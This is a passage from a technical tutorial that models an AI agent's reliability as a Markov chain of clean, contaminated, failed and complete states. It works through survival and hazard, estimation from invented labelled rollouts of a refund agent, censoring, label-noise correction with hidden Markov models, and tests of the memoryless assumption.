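The fundamental matrix shows that a rise in *r* reduces the risk of failure more when it is matched by a fall in *b* than by a fall in the chance of staying contaminated. Suppose a new checking tool raises *r* from 0.20 to 0.24. If the agent would otherwise have stayed contaminated on the steps where it now recovers, the risk of failure falls from 10.7 to 9.4 percent. If those steps would have been fatal, *b* drops to 0.01 and the risk falls to 2.3 percent.

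The difference arises because the chance of completing the task is 89.3 percent from the clean state, 71.4 percent from the contaminated state, and zero after failure. Moving to clean therefore raises an agent's chance of completion by 89.3 points if it would otherwise have failed, but by only 17.9 points if it would otherwise have stayed contaminated.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for any small change to any chain, which is the average number of visits to the changed state times the size of the change times the gain per visit. For the first version of the tool, that is 2.14 × 0.04 × 0.179, or a 1.5-point drop in failure risk. The exact drop is 1.3 points. The estimate is too high because it ignores that a higher recovery rate also shortens the time spent contaminated. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the general matrix formula, with a bound on its error, and recommends using it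 to decide which changes deserve a new benchmark run. The formula can't replace the run, because a tool that changes one probability may change others too.

### Deployments that have no finish

Setting *g* to zero models an agent whose task never ends, such as one that answers a shop's messages month after month. In the clean state, the agent then has a 97 percent chance of staying clean and a 3 percent chance of error at each step, while the contaminated row is unchanged. The agent is certain to fail eventually, so the useful measure is the time to failure.

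The agent's history alternates between clean spells and contaminated spells. A clean spell lasts 1/*q* steps on average, or 33.3. A contaminated spell lasts 1/(*r* + *b*), or 4 steps, and it ends in failure one time in five, so on average the agent goes through five rounds before it fails. Five rounds of 37.3 steps make 187 steps. In symbols:

mean steps to failure from clean = (*r* + *b*)/*b* × (1/*q* + 1/(*r* + *b*)) = (*q* + *r* + *b*)/(*qb*)

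The fundamental matrix gives the same total, split into 167 steps in the clean state and 20 in the contaminated state. Without recovery, the agent goes through only one round, with the same clean spell of 33.3 steps and then a contaminated spell of 20, for a total of 53.

Both agents take an average of 20 steps from the contaminated state before failing, because each of those steps has a 0.05 probability of causing failure. Recovery increases the number of clean steps between the contaminated ones.

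The mean time to failure is 187 steps, but half of all deployments have failed by step 131. A few very long runs raise the mean and produce a standard deviation of about 183 steps, almost as large as the mean. Only 37 percent of deployments last beyond step 187, so a human review scheduled for that step would usually come too late.

### Survival over short and long runs

The survival probability shows this spread directly. Its value after *n* steps is the sum of the two entries in the clean row of *Qⁿ*, using the new *Q*. This sum is the chance of being either clean or contaminated, and so of not having failed.

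| Steps | Survival with *r* = 0.20 | Survival with *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 82.2% |
| 50 | 77.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 59.0% | 11.0% |
| 200 | 34.1% | 0.6% |

In a ten-step test, an agent that recovers from most of its errors looks almost the same as one that never recovers. In a hundred such tests, the first would fail three or four times and the second five or six, a difference that chance could easily hide. At 20 steps, their failure rates differ by 9 percentage points. At 200 steps, the recovering agent is about 61 times as likely as the other to be still running.

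The gap opens slowly because an unrepaired error takes 20 steps on average to become fatal. A shorter test ends before most errors would become fatal, whether or not the agent would have repaired them. Because the formula *pⁿ* treats every error as immediately fatal, it is too pessimistic even for an agent without recovery. With *p* = 0.97, the formula gives a 50% probability of failure by step 23, while in the chain an agent that never recovers reaches 50% at step 44.

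### Why the hazard rises and then levels off

Survival and hazard can each be calculated from the other. Wang and colleagues write the probability of surviving *N* steps as the product of (1 − hazard) over those steps. In the chain, the hazard at any step is *b* times the share of surviving agents that are contaminated just before that step.

If a thousand copies of the agent all start clean, the hazard is zero at step 1. About 30 copies are contaminated after that step, so the hazard at step 2 is 0.0015. New errors at first outnumber recoveries and failures, so the contaminated group grows, and the hazard rises to 0.0039 at step 5 and 0.0052 at step 10. As the group grows, it also loses more members to recovery and failure at each step. Its share of the surviving copies stops growing at about 10.9 percent, and the hazard then stays at 0.05 × 0.109, or 0.00546 per step.

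Only the mix of survivors changes, while *q*, *r* and *b* stay constant. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, warn that the shape of a hazard curve is hard to interpret, and propose explaining it through a process that runs until it first reaches some end point. Technion's *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* gives the general rule for continuous-time processes, which is also used here. The hazard rate is the sum, over all states, of the failure rate from each state multiplied by the share of survivors in that state.

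The long-run hazard comes from the matrix *Q*. When the mix of survivors has settled, one more step leaves the proportions as they were and shrinks the numbers in both states by the same factor. Mathematicians call such a factor an *eigenvalue* of *Q*. A two-by-two matrix has two of them, which here solve the equation *λ*² − 1.72*λ* + 0.7215 = 0, where 1.72 is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q* and 0.7215 is its determinant. The solutions are 0.9945 and 0.7255, and together they give the whole survival curve for an agent that starts clean:

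survival after *n* steps = 1.0203 × 0.99454ⁿ − 0.0203 × 0.72546ⁿ

The second term soon becomes negligible. After that, a fraction 0.9945 of the survivors get through each step, so the hazard is 1 − 0.9945, or 0.0055 to four places. The number of survivors halves about every 127 steps (the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of the larger eigenvalue). The smaller eigenvalue determines how fast the hazard settles. In this example, the gap between the hazard and its long-run value shrinks by roughly a quarter at each step and is almost gone by step 20.

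Before that point, failure is less likely at each step than it will be later. If a team raised the 96.5 percent survival rate over ten steps to the twentieth power, it would predict that 49 percent of deployments survive 200 steps, but the chain gives 34 percent. The team's prediction is too high because it assumes that every block of ten steps begins with a clean agent.

The settled mix is called a *quasi-stationary distribution*. Unlike an ordinary stationary distribution, it describes only the agents that have not yet failed. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) gives the theorem that if the agent can get from any transient state to any other, exactly one such mix exists, and survivors approach it from every starting state. *Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity* (2019)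 also requires that the chain does not cycle through its states with a fixed period. This condition is met here because the agent can stay in its current state.

An agent that never recovers breaks the first condition because it can't return to the clean state, so its long-run hazard depends on its starting state. Agents that start contaminated have a constant hazard of 0.05 per step. Among agents that start clean, the contaminated share of survivors rises to 60 percent and the hazard rises to 0.03 per step, more than five times that of the recovering agent.

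The largest eigenvalue also shows how quickly episodes end in tasks that do finish. For the task episode it is 0.95, so the share of episodes still running falls by 5 percent per step. The average episode lasts only 20 steps, but the completion rate takes 88 steps to come within one percentage point of its final 89.3 percent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same eigenvalue to derive a cautious step budget for chains of any size.

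### Which probability matters most

Wang and colleagues describe the deployment chain with no completion state in an appendix to their study of failed runs. They use the same *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, and say the curves are illustrations computed from values with no data behind them. They report that raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 increases the probability of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the probability of being clean at step 100 from about 0.05 to about 0.6. They conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on the recovery rate.

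Their figures are right. Recalculating them gives survival of 0.11 and 0.64, and a clean finish in 0.05 and 0.58 of cases. The conclusion is harder to accept, because they varied only *r*. Changing each probability by a factor of two, from the starting point of *r* = 0.20, gives a different picture:

| Change | Mean steps to failure | Survival at 200 steps | Failure in the task episode |
|---|---|---|---|
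| None | 187 | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Double *r* to 0.40 | 320 | 53.6% | 6.3% |
| Halve *b* to 0.025 | 340 | 55.8% | 6.3% |
| Halve *q* to 0.015 | 353 | 57.0% | 5.7% |

Recovery has a slightly smaller effect on long-run survival than the other two probabilities. The gap is wider when each probability changes by one percentage point. From the same baseline of 187 steps, raising *r* by one point adds 7 steps, while lowering *b* by the same amount adds 38 and lowering *q* adds 83.

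Raising *r* also has a limited effect. With *b* at 0.05, *r* cannot exceed 0.95, and even then the agent lasts only 687 steps on average, because each error still has a 5% chance of being fatal. Reducing *q* or *b* can increase the average without limit. If *q* falls to a tenth of its original value while *r* and *b* stay the same, the agent lasts 1,687 steps on average.

Wang and colleagues show how much an agent with no recovery gains from acquiring some. To reach a mean of 187 steps without ever repairing an error, the agent would have to cut its error rate by four fifths, from 0.03 to 0.006. For such an agent, working on recovery may well be a better use of effort than reducing errors. For an agent that already repairs four errors out of five, the formula gives no reason to prioritize recovery, and the choice depends on which probability is easiest to change, which the chain does not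 model.

Mean survival time also doesn't show an important difference between the two middle rows of the table. Doubling *r* and halving *b* both give the agent an average of 300 clean steps before it fails. Halving *b* gives a total that is 20 steps longer, but the agent spends all of those extra steps with an unrepaired error. If the agent issues refunds, more customers could receive the wrong amount during those steps. An operator should therefore look at clean steps separately, as Wang and colleagues do when they plot the chance of a clean finish next to the chance of survival.

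## Estimating transition probabilities from labelled rollouts

The counts below are invented. They describe 200 labelled rollouts of the refund agent, each of which started in the clean state and ran until the agent finished or failed.

| From ↓ to → | Clean | Contaminated | Failed | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 3,285 | 107 | 0 | 179 | 3,571 |
| **Contaminated** | 86 | 321 | 21 | 0 | 428 |

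The counts pass two checks. The 179 completions and 21 failures add up to the 200 rollouts, and the agent entered the contaminated state 107 times and left it 107 times (86 recoveries and 21 failures).

### From counts to probabilities

Multiplying together the probabilities of all the moves in the 200 rollouts gives

(1 − *q* − *g*)³²⁸⁵ × *q*¹⁰⁷ × *g*¹⁷⁹ × *r*⁸⁶ × (1 − *r* − *b*)³²¹ × *b*²¹.

This product does not depend on the order of the moves. As *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015) explains, the table of counts therefore contains everything in the data that matters for fitting the chain, and a team can add up the tables from separate runs.

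The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the set of probabilities that makes this product as large as possible. For the clean row, that means maximising 107 log *q* + 179 log *g* + 3,285 log(1 − *q* − *g*). At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another leaves the sum unchanged, so 107/*q* = 179/*g* = 3,285/(1 − *q* − *g*). The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts, and since they add up to 1, each equals its count divided by the row total.

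| Probability | Estimate | Standard error, as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *q* (error) | 107/3,571 = 3.00% | 9.5% |
| *g* (completion) | 179/3,571 = 5.01% | 7.3% |
| *r* (recovery) | 86/428 = 20.1% | 9.6% |
| *b* (final failure) | 21/428 = 4.91% | 21.3% |

The standard error of a probability *p* estimated from *n* visits is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Gavrilopoulos, Trevezas and Votsi (2026), in *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains*, trace the estimator back to Anderson and Goodman in 1957 and Billingsley in 1961. They note that errors in different rows are uncorrelated in large samples. Errors within a row are correlated because a step that ends in recovery can't also end in failure.

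Their theorem concerns one long run of a chain that keeps returning to every state, but each of the agent's episodes ends, so more data can come only from more episodes. *Robust Parametric Inference for Finite Markov Chains* (2020) reaches the same large-sample formula for a longer sequence as for more sequences.

### Why 21 failures matter more than 4,000 steps

In a continuing deployment, the agent moves on to the next customer after each refund. A completed task then counts as one more clean step, so *q* stays at 107 in 3,571. With the estimated probabilities, the mean time to failure, (*q* + *r* + *b*)/(*qb*), is 190 steps.

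The *delta method* estimates the uncertainty in this figure by multiplying the error in each of the three probabilities by the figure's sensitivity to it. The mean time falls by 0.89 percent for a 1 percent rise in *q* and by 0.82 percent for a 1 percent rise in *b*, and it increases by 0.72 percent for a 1 percent rise in *r*. Combining these sensitivities with the standard errors above, and allowing for the dependence between *r* and *b*, gives a standard error of about 21 percent. The error in *b* accounts for two thirds of the variance.

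When every rollout starts clean and runs to its end, the formula simplifies exactly to the total number of steps divided by the number of failures, or 3,999/21. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of failures, because the number of steps is large and fairly stable. A count of 21 rare events typically varies by about √21 between samples, which is 22 percent of 21. If a safer agent had 21 failures in 40,000 steps, the standard error would still be about 22 percent. To reduce the standard error to 10 percent, the team in the example would need about 96 failures, which would take around 910 rollouts.

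A symmetric 95 percent interval would run from 111 to 270 steps. Estimates of a mean time to failure are skewed to the right, so it is better to calculate the interval on the logarithm of the mean, which gives roughly 125 to 290 steps. Gavrilopoulos and colleagues simulated a three-state chain with a true mean of 6.90 steps. With 500 steps of data, both ends of the symmetric interval were too low, by 0.27 and 0.38 steps. With 10,000 steps, these differences almost vanished.

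The same kind of cancellation applies to the failure probability of a single task. The fitted chain gives 10.5 percent, which is exactly the raw failure rate in the test, 21 of 200. The chain therefore adds nothing for tasks like those in the test if every run went to the end. It is useful when the team stopped some runs early, or wants to estimate the failure probability for a different task length or recovery rate.

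### A distribution for each row

A Bayesian estimate gives a distribution over possible values instead of a single best value. The usual choice for a row of a transition table is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which is defined over sets of probabilities that add up to 1 and has one parameter for each outcome. The update adds each outcome's observed count to its parameter.

For the contaminated row, a flat prior has parameters 1, 1 and 1 for recovery, staying and failure. Adding the counts 86, 321 and 21 gives a posterior with parameters 87, 322 and 22. The failure probability *b* has a mean of 22/431, or 5.1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of lying between 3.2 and 7.4 percent.

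To estimate the mean time to failure, the team draws a clean row and a contaminated row from their posteriors, puts them into the formula, and repeats this a few thousand times. The results average 192 steps, and the middle 95 percent again run from about 125 to 290. The prior has little influence here because it adds only one failure to the 21 observed.

Pasanisi, Fu and Bousquet (2010), in *Estimating Discrete Markov Models From Various Incomplete Data Schemes*, recommend this approach for industrial machinery. They work for the French electricity company EDF, where engineers need the uncertainty in quantities such as the mean time before a machine fails. Simulating from the posterior gives this uncertainty directly, while classical intervals are usually valid only for large samples.

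### Resampling whole episodes and whole tasks

All the intervals so far assume that each of the 428 contaminated steps is an independent draw with the same probabilities. If the chain isn't memoryless, treating every count as independent is a mistake, as *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* warns, and can make the intervals too narrow.

A *bootstrap* relaxes this assumption. The team draws 200 episodes from its 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recounts the moves and recalculates the mean time to failure. The spread of the results over many repetitions measures the uncertainty. The team draws whole episodes because steps within an episode share a customer, a conversation and any earlier mistakes. Drawing individual moves would break those links and bring back the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also resamples whole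 runs.

Even whole episodes are too small a unit to resample if the team ran each task several times, because attempts at the same task may not be independent. Suppose the 200 rollouts are five attempts at each of 40 tasks. Four tasks fail on every attempt, one fails once, and the other 35 never fail, which makes 21 failures. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate of 10.5 percent would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Resampling tasks instead of episodes raises it to 4.7 points. For predicting how the agent will do on new tasks, these 21 failures contain about as much information as four or five independent ones.

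Pooling also gives long episodes more weight. *Marginal Log-Likelihood Increments under Dirichlet-Smoothed Markov Estimation* (2026) gives an example with two cases, one with two transitions and the other with ten. Sampling by case gives them equal weight, while sampling by transition gives them weights of 1/6 and 5/6. For an agent, suppose that half of the tasks take 10 clean steps with a 1 percent error rate, and the other half take 40 with a 5 percent error rate. The pooled *q* is 4.2 percent, although the average over tasks is 3 percent. The pooled figure suits a deployment with the same mix of steps because it describes an average step, but it does not describe a typical task.

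The bootstrap works poorly when failures are very rare. With two failures in 200 independent rollouts, about 13 percent of the resamples contain no failures and give an infinite estimated time to failure. With no failures in the original data, every resample also has none, so the interval shrinks to a single value and greatly overstates the certainty that the agent never fails.

### Smoothing and failures that nobody has seen

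The common remedy for zero counts is *smoothing*, which adds a small pseudo-count *α* to each outcome's count before dividing. With *K* possible outcomes, the estimate for an outcome seen *n* times in *N* visits becomes (*n* + *α*)/(*N* + *Kα*). This is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to *α*, so smoothing assumes that prior even when the team doesn't intend it. Smoothing is reasonable for predicting an agent's next action, since a zero estimate would rule out any action not yet seen, but it is hazardous for estimating rare failures in long deployments.

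Suppose an agent has visited a state 500 times without failing, and the software adds one pseudo-count to each of four outcomes. The estimated failure probability is then 1/504 per visit, which is nonzero only because of this prior. Over 1,000 visits, the predicted chance of survival is (503/504)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 14 percent.

| Pseudo-count per outcome | Failure probability per visit | Survival over 1,000 visits | Survival averaged over the posterior |
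|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198% | 14% | 33% |
| 1/4 | 0.050% | 61% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 98% | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | no proper posterior |

The second row follows *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022), which gives each of its 21 states a pseudo-count of 1/21, so the pseudo-counts in each transition row add up to one imaginary observation. The last column averages over all plausible failure probabilities instead of using their mean. This raises the forecast, but the forecast still depends just as much on the prior.

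The data alone support a reasonable upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure probability per visit, because at that rate an agent would still get through 500 visits without failing about 5 percent of the time. Only about one agent in 400 would survive 1,000 visits at the same rate. Five hundred visits without a failure are therefore compatible with both near-certain survival and near-certain failure over 1,000 visits, and changing *α* cannot narrow that range.

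*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which estimates transitions from recorded agent runs, proves that the bias from smoothing vanishes as the number of recorded visits to a state grows. But in deployment the remaining bias accumulates with each visit to the state, so a bias of 1/504 per visit amounts to about two expected failures over 1,000 visits.

Smoothing can distort estimates even more in a chain with many states, because it gives probability to moves that the process can't make. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* gives an example with 101 states in a row and a narrow bottleneck between the two halves. Crossing from one end to the far half takes 200,000 steps on average. A flat prior gave some probability to moves between all of the roughly 10,000 pairs of states, including jumps over the bottleneck, and produced an estimate of about 2,000 steps. A *sparse prior*,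 which keeps the probability of unseen moves at zero, gave a range of 150,000 to 270,000 steps.

The sparse prior suits that example because the missing moves are impossible. For an agent's failures, it would wrongly treat moves that haven't been observed as impossible. *Efficient Bayesian estimation of Markov model transition matrices with given stationary distribution* (2013) also notes that a finite sample may not be enough to distinguish very small probabilities from zero. A modeller should therefore decide which moves are impossible before looking at the counts, and not apply smoothing to those moves. In the four-state table, one pseudo-count for a direct move from clean to failed would add a 22nd failure that never happened and cut the estimated mean time by about 5 percent.

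The prior for a transition that is possible but unseen should come from outside evidence, such as incident records for an earlier version of the agent. *Multiple Lac-mediated loops revealed by Bayesian statistics and tethered particle motion* (2014), a study of DNA molecules, sets its prior through an expected lifetime and a total number of pseudo-counts, and warns that too small a total favours tables full of near-zero probabilities. Suppose a team expects one failure in 10,000 visits but gives this belief a total weight of one pseudo-count. After 500 visits without failure, the estimate falls to one in five million, which 500 visits can't justify. With a total weight of 10,000, it falls only to one in 10,500.

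### Episodes that stopped early

A censored episode still contains useful data. If the agent made 20 moves before it reached a step limit, the table should include those 20 moves but no final move to failed or complete. Discarding the episode or inventing an ending for it changes the estimates a great deal.

The example agent from the previous section has *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.20 and *b* = *g* = 0.05. If each rollout is stopped after 20 steps, then out of 200 rollouts, on average 116 will have completed, 12 will have failed and 72 will still be running. The table shows the mean time to failure that a team would estimate from these averages for a continuing deployment.

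| Treatment of the 72 stopped rollouts | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|
| Count their observed moves only | 187 steps |
| Discard them | 94 steps |
| Score them as failures | 31 steps |

The first answer is correct. Discarding the stopped rollouts removes 1,440 steps in which nothing irreversible happened, which makes every ending look more frequent than it is. Dividing steps by failures no longer works either. It gives 212 steps, which is too high because some rollouts were stopped before their errors became fatal. Estimating *q*, *r* and *b* separately avoids this problem.

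A shop may have good reason to count a refund that isn't finished after 20 steps as failed. It should then state that rule and report timeouts as a separate outcome.

Whether a stopping rule biases the estimates depends on what triggers it. Pasanisi and colleagues give two conditions under which an analyst can ignore how data went missing: the rule must share no parameters with the chain, and the chance that an observation is missing must not depend on the missing value itself. A fixed step limit satisfies both conditions, as does a rule that stops the agent after five contaminated steps in a row, provided that it uses only the recorded states. This reasoning assumes that the chain is memoryless. If recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts, a short limit records mostly the early steps of errors, when recovery is more likely.

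Stopping a rollout isn't ordinary censoring when the decision to stop depends on what was about to happen. Pasanisi and colleagues give the example of a health study in which patients miss their check-up because they are in hospital. Similarly, a supervisor might watch the agent's screen and halt the run just before a wrong payment goes out. If she had stopped 10 of the 21 fatal payments in the count table, and the team had recorded those rollouts as censored, the contaminated row would contain 11 failures in 418 steps, and the estimated mean time to failure would be 332 steps instead of 190. To measure the agent alone, the team should count each of these stops as a failure that the supervisor prevented.

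Sometimes states are missing from the middle of a rollout, for instance because part of a log is lost. Pasanisi and colleagues then sum the probabilities of all the paths that could fill the gap. When a single state is missing, the matrix power *Q*² gives this sum. Since the calculation soon becomes unwieldy, they alternate between randomly drawing the missing states given the current probabilities and drawing new probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior given the completed table.

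### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels are harder to deal with than missing ones because nothing in the data identifies them. A false alarm usually adds a false error and then a false recovery to the transition counts, while one missed step in the middle of a contaminated spell adds a false recovery and then a false error.

Suppose the count table is correct, and an annotator independently labels the same states with a false alarm on 2 percent of the clean ones and a miss on 10 percent of the contaminated ones. Endings are easier to recognise, so assume those are right. On average, the annotator's table would look like this:

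| Quantity | Correct labels | Annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (clean to contaminated) | 107 | 188 |
| Recoveries (contaminated to clean) | 86 | 169 |
| *q* | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| *r* | 20.1% | 37.1% |
| *b* | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Average contaminated spell | 4.0 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Direct moves from clean to failed | 0 | 2 |
| Direct moves from contaminated to complete | 0 | 4 |

Only about 94 of the 188 apparent errors are real. Another 64 are false alarms between clean steps, and 29 come from missed steps inside a real error spell. Because the episode endings are labelled correctly, the overall failure rate is unaffected, and a team that checks only this rate won't notice the labelling errors. But the agent appears to make errors almost twice as often as it does, and to recover from them almost twice as fast. A team using these figures to choose between work on prevention and work on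 recovery could be misled.

A *hidden Markov model* can correct for this. It treats the true states as an unobserved chain and each label as a noisy reading of the current state, with error rates given by a *label-error matrix*. In the example, its rows are (0.98, 0.02) for clean states and (0.10, 0.90) for contaminated ones. Medical statisticians have used such models for misdiagnosed disease stages since at least 2003, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Multi-State Hidden Markov Models* (2018). *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) applies one to language models and puts Dirichlet priors on the rows of the hidden chain's transition matrix.

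The correction weighs each label against its neighbours. For example, a single "contaminated" label may fall between two states that are known to be clean. If the label is right, the agent made an error and repaired it at the next step, with probability 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0054. If it is a false alarm, the agent stayed clean twice, with probability 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.0169. Such a label is therefore right only 24 percent of the time. For two "contaminated" labels in a row, the same calculation gives an 88 percent chance that both are right, because two false alarms in succession are rare.

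The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the transition probabilities. It uses that guess and all the labels in a rollout to calculate the probability of each true state at every step. It then adds up the expected number of each kind of transition, recalculates the transition probabilities from those counts, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

The team should measure the label-error matrix separately by having careful annotators recheck a random sample of steps. *Hidden multistate models to study multimorbidity trajectories* (2026), a study of patients with several diseases, similarly estimates the link between hidden states and observations first, then holds it fixed.

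The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate because clean steps vastly outnumber contaminated ones. One can check this by applying the inverse of the matrix to the annotator's counts. With the correct false-alarm rate of 2 percent, this recovers the original 107 errors. A rate of 1 percent would give 142 errors, 3 percent would give 70, and 5 percent would leave none. If the team rechecks 100 clean steps and finds two false alarms, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 7 percent, which is too wide to be useful. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 clean steps.

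In principle, a team can sometimes skip the recheck and estimate the label errors from the labels themselves. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the distribution of three consecutive labels determines both the hidden chain and the error rates if the number of hidden states is known, no state's label distribution is a mixture of the others, and the transition matrix has full rank. For two states, full rank means that the next state depends on the current one. Even under these conditions, the answer is unique only up to swapping the names of the hidden states, so the mathematics alone can't determine which state is the contaminated one.

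The theorem assumes a stationary chain and exact knowledge of the distribution of its observations, which no finite sample provides. *Hidden multistate models to study multimorbidity trajectories* adds that such formal results are generally unavailable for more complex models. In practice, an agent that makes many small slips and corrects each at the next step produces nearly the same labels as a careful agent whose annotator often marks errors that did not occur. Separating the two requires assuming that the lengths of real contaminated spells follow the distribution the chain implies.

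Even a well-measured matrix works only if label errors are independent from step to step. An annotator who misses a wrong price will usually miss it for the entire spell. If that happened to 10 percent of the errors, the labels would omit about 11 of the 107 completely, and the model would have no back-and-forth label changes to correct. Rechecking isolated steps would reveal the 10 percent miss rate but not that the misses cover whole spells, so the careful annotators should also reread some complete rollouts.

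### Common mistakes and how they show

Most of these mistakes leave signs that a team can look for in the raw counts before it fits anything.

| Mistake | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Counting moves across the boundary between two rollouts | Moves out of failed or complete |
| Leaving out the last move of each rollout | Fewer moves into failed and complete than rollouts that ended |
| Scoring timeouts as failures | Failures pile up at the step limit, many of them directly from clean |
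| Discarding stopped rollouts | No rollout is still running at the limit, and the estimates shift when the limit changes |
| Treating a supervisor's intervention as ordinary censoring | Stops cluster just before payments and other irreversible actions |
| Smoothing a rare failure into existence | A failure probability above zero beside a raw count of zero, which roughly halves when the pseudo-count does |
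| Treating repeated attempts at a task as independent | The interval widens sharply when the team resamples tasks instead of rollouts |
| Taking noisy labels at face value | Far more one-step contaminated spells than *r* + *b* from carefully checked rollouts would predict, and moves that the chain rules out |
| Quoting the number of steps as the sample size | Thousands of steps but only a handful of failures, and no interval around the mean time to failure |

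## Testing whether the current state is enough

In the four-state chain, an agent that has just repaired an error and an agent that has never made one are both "clean", so they have the same chance of erring at the next step. If their actual chances differ, the formulas for failure risk and survival can be wrong. A team can check for a difference with the labelled rollouts it used to estimate the probabilities.

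### What counts as memory

If *Xₙ* is the state after step *n*, memorylessness means that

P(*Xₙ₊₁* | *X₁*, …, *Xₙ*) = P(*Xₙ₊₁* | *Xₙ*).

*Multiple imputation strategies for missing event times in a multi-state model analysis*, a paper on medical data, explains that under the Markov assumption the next move cannot depend on how long the process has been in its current state, or on anything that happened before it got there.

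Errors can persist even when the process is memoryless. In the running example, a clean agent has a 3 percent chance of being contaminated after its next step, and a contaminated agent has a 75 percent chance. One error therefore makes another bad step much more likely, but the chain already accounts for this because its state records the error. The memoryless assumption fails if an error still has an effect after the label returns to clean, or if an error becomes harder to repair the longer it lasts.

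*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measured whether departures from a task's usual path persist in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and studied the 515 combinations of model and task with both successes and failures. In 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, a call off the usual path raised the chance that the next call would also be off it by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1 percent. The estimate compares calls within the same run, so differences in how well runs go overall cannot alone explain it.

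Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. A memoryless chain with two states, on and off the path, behaves the same way. If each call directly affects only the next one, its effect shrinks by the same factor each time, from 22.7 points after one call to about 5 after two and 1 after three. A larger effect after two calls would be evidence of memory, but Lee's regression covers only the next call.

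Two of Lee's other results could also come from a memoryless chain. First, persistence was stronger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7 points). Sorting runs by outcome can produce such a gap in any chain, because runs that happened to get stuck are more likely to fail. Second, successful and failed runs followed the usual path about equally closely for the first half and separated clearly only near the end, which is consistent with the four-state chain, where the fatal error is always the last one.

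One of the paper's illustrations is harder to explain this way. In a task about a GitHub milestone, the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls as in its successful run, switched to a different tool at the sixth, and then made 32 more calls off the path. If each call had a 41 percent chance of staying off the path, the probability of 32 in a row would be below one in a trillion. The run was hand-picked, but a single chain for all runs would not produce one like it in 7,000 attempts.

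### First-order against second-order chains

In a *second-order* chain, the next state depends on the last two states. For the contaminated row, this means giving the first step after an error its own probabilities. Suppose the 428 contaminated steps in the refund agent's count table split as follows:

| Position within the error | Recovered | Stayed contaminated | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
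| First step | 36 | 66 | 5 | 107 |
| Later steps | 50 | 255 | 16 | 321 |

The recovery rate is 34 percent at the first step and 16 percent afterwards. A *likelihood-ratio test* shows whether chance could explain the gap. For each of the six cells, the team multiplies the observed count by the logarithm of its ratio to the count the first-order chain predicts. Doubling the sum of these results gives 15.2. Because the second-order row has two more free probabilities than the first-order one, a first-order chain would produce a value this high about once in 2,000 samples.

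Fit alone isn't enough to tell whether the current state is sufficient, because a higher-order chain always fits at least as well as a lower-order one. Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, generated clicks at random and found that the likelihood still rose with the order. *Akaike's information criterion* (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter. Here the penalty is 4 and the gain in fit is 15.2, so the second-order chain has the lower, and therefore better, AIC.

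The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) penalises each parameter by the logarithm of the sample size. If the team counts only the 428 contaminated steps, the penalty for the second-order chain's extra parameters is 12.1, and BIC still favours that chain. If it counts all 3,999 steps, the penalty is 16.6 and BIC favours the first-order chain. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) notes that BIC finds the right order given enough data while AIC may not, but that AIC does better in small samples. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) warns that the likelihood-ratio test favours a second-order chain more often for long pieces of music than for short ones.

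These comparisons are weakest at showing whether a repaired error has lasting effects, which is the question that matters most in the four-state chain. A second-order chain gives separate probabilities only to the first clean step after a recovery, and the 200 rollouts contain just 86 such steps. The agent would make two or three errors in those steps at the usual error rate of 3 percent and about five at twice that rate, so chance could easily hide the difference. An effect that appears only several steps after the recovery would not show up.

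When a chain has many states, there may be too little data to detect memory. Singer and colleagues studied how people click through websites. When they treated each page as a state, every method selected a chain of order zero or one, because the number of parameters grew faster than the data could support. When they grouped the pages by topic, the best order was two or three. A chain with dozens of states may therefore pass the test only because the sample is small. The grouping may also have created some of the memory, since merging states often produces memory even when the original chain has none.

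### How long errors last

In the four-state chain, an agent in the contaminated state leaves it with the same probability, *r* + *b*, at every step. Its *sojourn time*, the number of consecutive steps it spends there, therefore follows a *geometric distribution*, so it equals *k* with probability (1 − *r* − *b*)ᵏ⁻¹ × (*r* + *b*). If *r* + *b* is 0.25, a quarter of errors end at the first step, a quarter of the remainder end at the second, and so on. Errors that end in recovery have the same distribution of lengths as errors that end in failure.

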